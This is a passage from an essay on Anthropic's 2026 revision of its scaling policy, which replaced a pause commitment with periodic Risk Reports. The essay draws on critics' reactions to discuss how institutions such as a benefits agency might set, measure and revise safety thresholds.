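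Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected a model to cross each threshold at a recognisable point, but found a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. And if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the world might become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

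By Karnofsky's account, the thresholds in Anthropic's old policy were distorting the measurements they depended on. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

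Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it will grade its own progress. It kept its existing safeguards.

Critics mostly objected to the loss of a binding promise. Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a clear line, a company can justify each small increase in danger and never reach a point that calls for alarm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the change a gut punch, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to make it. He considers the company's experiment in restricting itself over. Yudkowsky replied that he had always thought the policy empty, and a reader of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's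 post asked where he had said so in advance.

Williams and Freund's first reaction was also negative, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably mainly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports make the company more transparent. They worried less than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. Using that escape clause would have given the company a reason to play down the risk it was adding. They prefer an honest policy to a strict one that nobody will follow. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

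The timing looks bad, but it isn't conclusive. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and that waiting until the last possible moment would have set a worse example to other companies. He also says Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. A company would probably rewrite its policy as the consequences of keeping it became clear, whether it had honestly found a flaw or lost its nerve, so outsiders can't tell from the date which happened.

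They can still learn from the case, even if everyone involved acted in good faith. The company took the measurements, judged the results, would have borne the cost of the pause, and could change the rule. The benefits agency would do better to separate these roles, with one body planting the errors, another ordering the freeze, and the legislature setting the limit. Its task is also easier in some ways, because it has no competitors and because counting caseworkers who pass a test is simpler than deciding whether a model could replace a researcher. Private firms face competition, as Anthropic does, so a limit that applies to one bank would be much harder to keep than a law that applies to every bank.

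Karnofsky concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, which suggests that the first response should be one people would be willing to carry out. A freeze on new types of claim would be a nuisance, but an inspector might order it. If the only available response were to switch the system off and leave millions of people waiting for payments, the inspector would have a strong reason to decide that 59% was close enough to 60%.

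Thresholds need to be open to change, since some will turn out to be badly chosen. Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026. One strengthened outside scrutiny by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic's board still approves any change to the policy, and OpenAI likewise decides for itself when its 2026 pauses end.

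The agency could be allowed to propose a new limit if the change took effect only after a delay and the agency kept publishing its readings against the old one. If the legislature lowered the limit from 60% to 45% in the fifth year, the next report would still have to show the 55% reading alongside the original 60% limit and the starting value of 80%.
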